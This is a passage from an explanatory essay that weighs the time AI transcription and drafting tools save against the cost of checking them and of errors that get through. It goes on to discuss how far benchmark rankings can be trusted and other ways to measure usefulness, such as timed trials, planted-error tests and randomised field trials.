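Whether a tool is worth using depends on what happens after it produces its output. The net benefit in time is:

Net benefit = time by hand − (running + checking + fixing) − expected loss from missed errors

The journalist's interview can serve as an example, with figures assumed to keep the arithmetic simple. The recording lasts an hour and contains 9,000 words. Typing it by hand takes 240 minutes. Checking the machine transcript takes 60 minutes, because she listens to the whole recording once, plus 5 seconds to fix each error. The recogniser's running time is short enough to count as zero.

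At an error rate of 2 percent, the transcript has 180 errors, which take 15 minutes to fix, so she saves 240 − 60 − 15 = 165 minutes. At 10 percent, there are 900 errors and she saves 105 minutes. She breaks even at 24 percent, where fixing 2,160 errors takes the three hours left after checking.

On these assumptions, a mediocre recogniser is still very useful, and the difference between the best dedicated and general models is small. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, would make 250 errors and save her 159 minutes, 6 fewer than MAI-Transcribe-2. How quickly she works affects the result more. If each fix took 10 seconds, as it might if she had to rewind, she would save 150 minutes at a 2 percent error rate but only 30 at 10 percent, and would break even at 12 percent.

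So far the calculation assumes that she catches every error that matters. Suppose instead that a wrong merger price gets into the article, and that dealing with the correction and complaints takes an eight-hour day (480 minutes). The table shows the time saved if this never happens, if it happens in one interview out of ten, and in an interview where it happens.

| Error rate | No costly error | Average with one costly error in ten interviews | Interview with a costly error |
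|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 165 minutes | 117 minutes | −315 minutes |
| 10% | 105 minutes | 57 minutes | −375 minutes |
| 24% | 0 minutes | −48 minutes | −480 minutes |

One costly error cancels the savings from almost three interviews at the 2 percent rate, and from more than four at 10 percent. At 2 percent, she would still save on average unless such errors occurred in more than about one interview in three.

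The table uses the same risk for every row, which makes the less accurate tools look better than they are. More errors in a transcript usually mean more chances to miss a costly one. At a 2 percent error rate, the tool is worthwhile as long as fewer than one error in about 520 is both missed and costly. At 10 percent, the limit is one in about 4,100, because there are five times as many errors and the tool saves less time to offset them.

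The formula can also help her decide how much to check. Skipping the check would save her another 75 minutes at the 2 percent rate, including the time she would have spent on fixes. Skipping it is worthwhile only if checking reduces the chance of losing a day by less than about 16 percentage points, which is probably the case for a transcript she will only search. If she plans to print ten quotations, she could replay just those in perhaps 10 minutes and remove most of the risk.

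People who type transcripts by hand also make mistakes, so the expected loss should include only the extra risk from using the tool. The "time by hand" term is misleading when nobody would have done the work, as with Doctorow's podcasts. In that case, it is better to start from what the result is worth to the user.

The editor's memo is harder to put into the formula. Suppose writing it by hand takes 240 minutes, checking the model's version takes 120 and rewriting takes 60, so the editor saves an hour. But if relying on the model's memo adds a 1 percent chance of wasting 100 working days on a podcast that fails, the expected loss is one working day. Nobody knows the true probability, and the editor may never find out whether the memo caused the failure.

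The memo may still be a good use of AI despite this uncertainty. In the Copilot pilot, drafting reports saved more time per use than dealing with meetings. A task that is hard to check can still be worth delegating when the work takes a long time and mistakes would do little harm.

### What benchmarks can and cannot show

The journalist could find a recogniser's error rate on a leaderboard, but she would still have to ask whether the benchmark measures what she needs. Researchers call this validity. A benchmark with accurate reference answers and careful scoring can still be a poor guide to the work someone wants to do.

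Oh applied the three tests used on the speech recognition leaderboard to nine others, to check whether their rankings reflect solid leads. On a benchmark that tests language models with exam questions in 57 subjects, the higher-ranked system failed at least one test in 39 percent of pairs, compared with 75 percent on a time-series forecasting benchmark. The speech recognition leaderboard, at 46 percent, was in the better half of the ten but did worse than all three that tested language or vision-language models, so a narrow task doesn't necessarily produce a more reliable ranking.

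Adding more material to a benchmark may not make its rankings less fragile. Oh found that rankings based on 7 of the 57 exam subjects were about as fragile as those based on all 57. The choice of score can matter more. On the forecasting test, using squared errors, which give more weight to a few large mistakes, raised the share of doubtful pairs from 62 to 75 percent with the same models and data.

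A stable ranking can still give a false impression of how a tool performs at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared two kinds of estimate of how long a task can be before AI's success rate falls below 80 percent. The estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark estimates indirectly, from a general index of AI capabilities, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But only a very large error would explain such a big difference, and benchmark designers do tend to choose tidy tasks with clear endings.

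Speech recognition has a similar but smaller gap between audiobooks and medical consultations. A hospital can discover this in an afternoon by transcribing a few of its own recordings, but finding out how well a model writes strategy memos takes much longer.

### Other ways to measure usefulness

Critical-value accuracy counts only the items that someone will act on, such as names, doses and totals. It can show differences that word error rate doesn't, as Zhong and Bezzam found with Whisper and Parakeet. It also helps to estimate the expected loss in the formula, because errors in these items are the most likely to cause losses. But somebody has to choose the items in advance, and the measure treats all wrong values alike. For example, an email to an impossible address bounces, so the sender finds out, while one to a stranger's valid address may cause trouble.

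You can also test whether the next step works, as the accountant could with the accounting software. This catches formatting problems that a character accuracy test would miss, and it ignores harmless errors. But the software may reject a correct table because of a bug, or accept a payment to the wrong account because that account exists. The risk of missing an error is greater when the next step is a language model, which can turn a misheard sentence into a fluent paragraph of a doctor's note.

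Timing people as they work, including the corrections, measures most of the formula directly. For each interview, the journalist could toss a coin to decide whether to type the transcript by hand or correct a machine transcript, then time herself from opening the file until the text is ready to use. A stopwatch is more reliable than her own estimate, as METR's trial of programmers showed.

Measuring only time rewards careless checking, because the fastest editor may be the one who misses the most errors. A newsroom can test for this by planting known errors in its transcripts. If it plants 20 and the editor finds 16, she is probably also missing about a fifth of the recogniser's own errors, or 36 of the 180 in a typical interview. The planted errors have to be as plausible as real ones, or the test will overstate her accuracy. A timed test also needs enough people and tasks, which the Copilot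 evaluators' observations lacked.

In blind preference tests, such as OCR Arena's, people vote between unnamed models, so a famous name can't influence the choice. These tests can also cover qualities that are hard to define, such as whether a memo is clear. But people reward what they notice, which may be neatness more than accuracy. Oh cites research in which the order and length of the answers changed the rankings. Showing each pair in both orders removes the effect of order, but long answers would still have an advantage.

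Academic peer review is another kind of blind judgement, and several AI developers have submitted machine-written papers to conferences. Kirgis and colleagues warn that an acceptance is weak evidence of a system's reliability, because a developer can easily submit many papers and announce only the successes. A company choosing a tool faces the same problem when a supplier shows it a few excellent examples. The company should ask to see every output from a batch of files it chose itself.

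For open-ended work, expert grading can be more detailed than a vote. Welleck had each scientist list the conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet, which made it possible to grade research that had no reference answer. None of the 135 papers met all of its conditions. But such a strict standard is a poor measure of whether a failed paper would have saved the scientist any work.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent a question that its graders had already answered, and this method would also work in an office. The editor could choose a decision that the newspaper made last year, give a chat model only the documents available at the time, and ask the people involved to grade its memo. They would know which facts mattered and which tempting ideas had failed. But they might favour a memo that agreed with their decision, and grading each memo properly would take hours, so the newspaper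 could grade only a few.

Randomised field trials come closest to measuring net benefit. They compare people who have a tool with similar people who don't, during normal work, so the results reflect the time spent learning the tool and the times when people don't use it. But a low average can hide a large benefit for the few who use the tool often, and a trial of a combined product, such as an AI scribe, can't show which part helped.

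Trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. The physicians in UCLA's trial used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. A serious error that happens, on average, once in 20,000 visits would have almost an even chance of not appearing in that trial, although a large health system might see several a year. The results also date quickly because suppliers keep changing their products.

A small newsroom can't run a trial like that, but it can estimate the terms of the formula. It could time how long staff take to correct the transcripts of ten ordinary interviews, planting errors to estimate how many they miss. It could then record every published mistake that began in a transcript and how long it took to fix.
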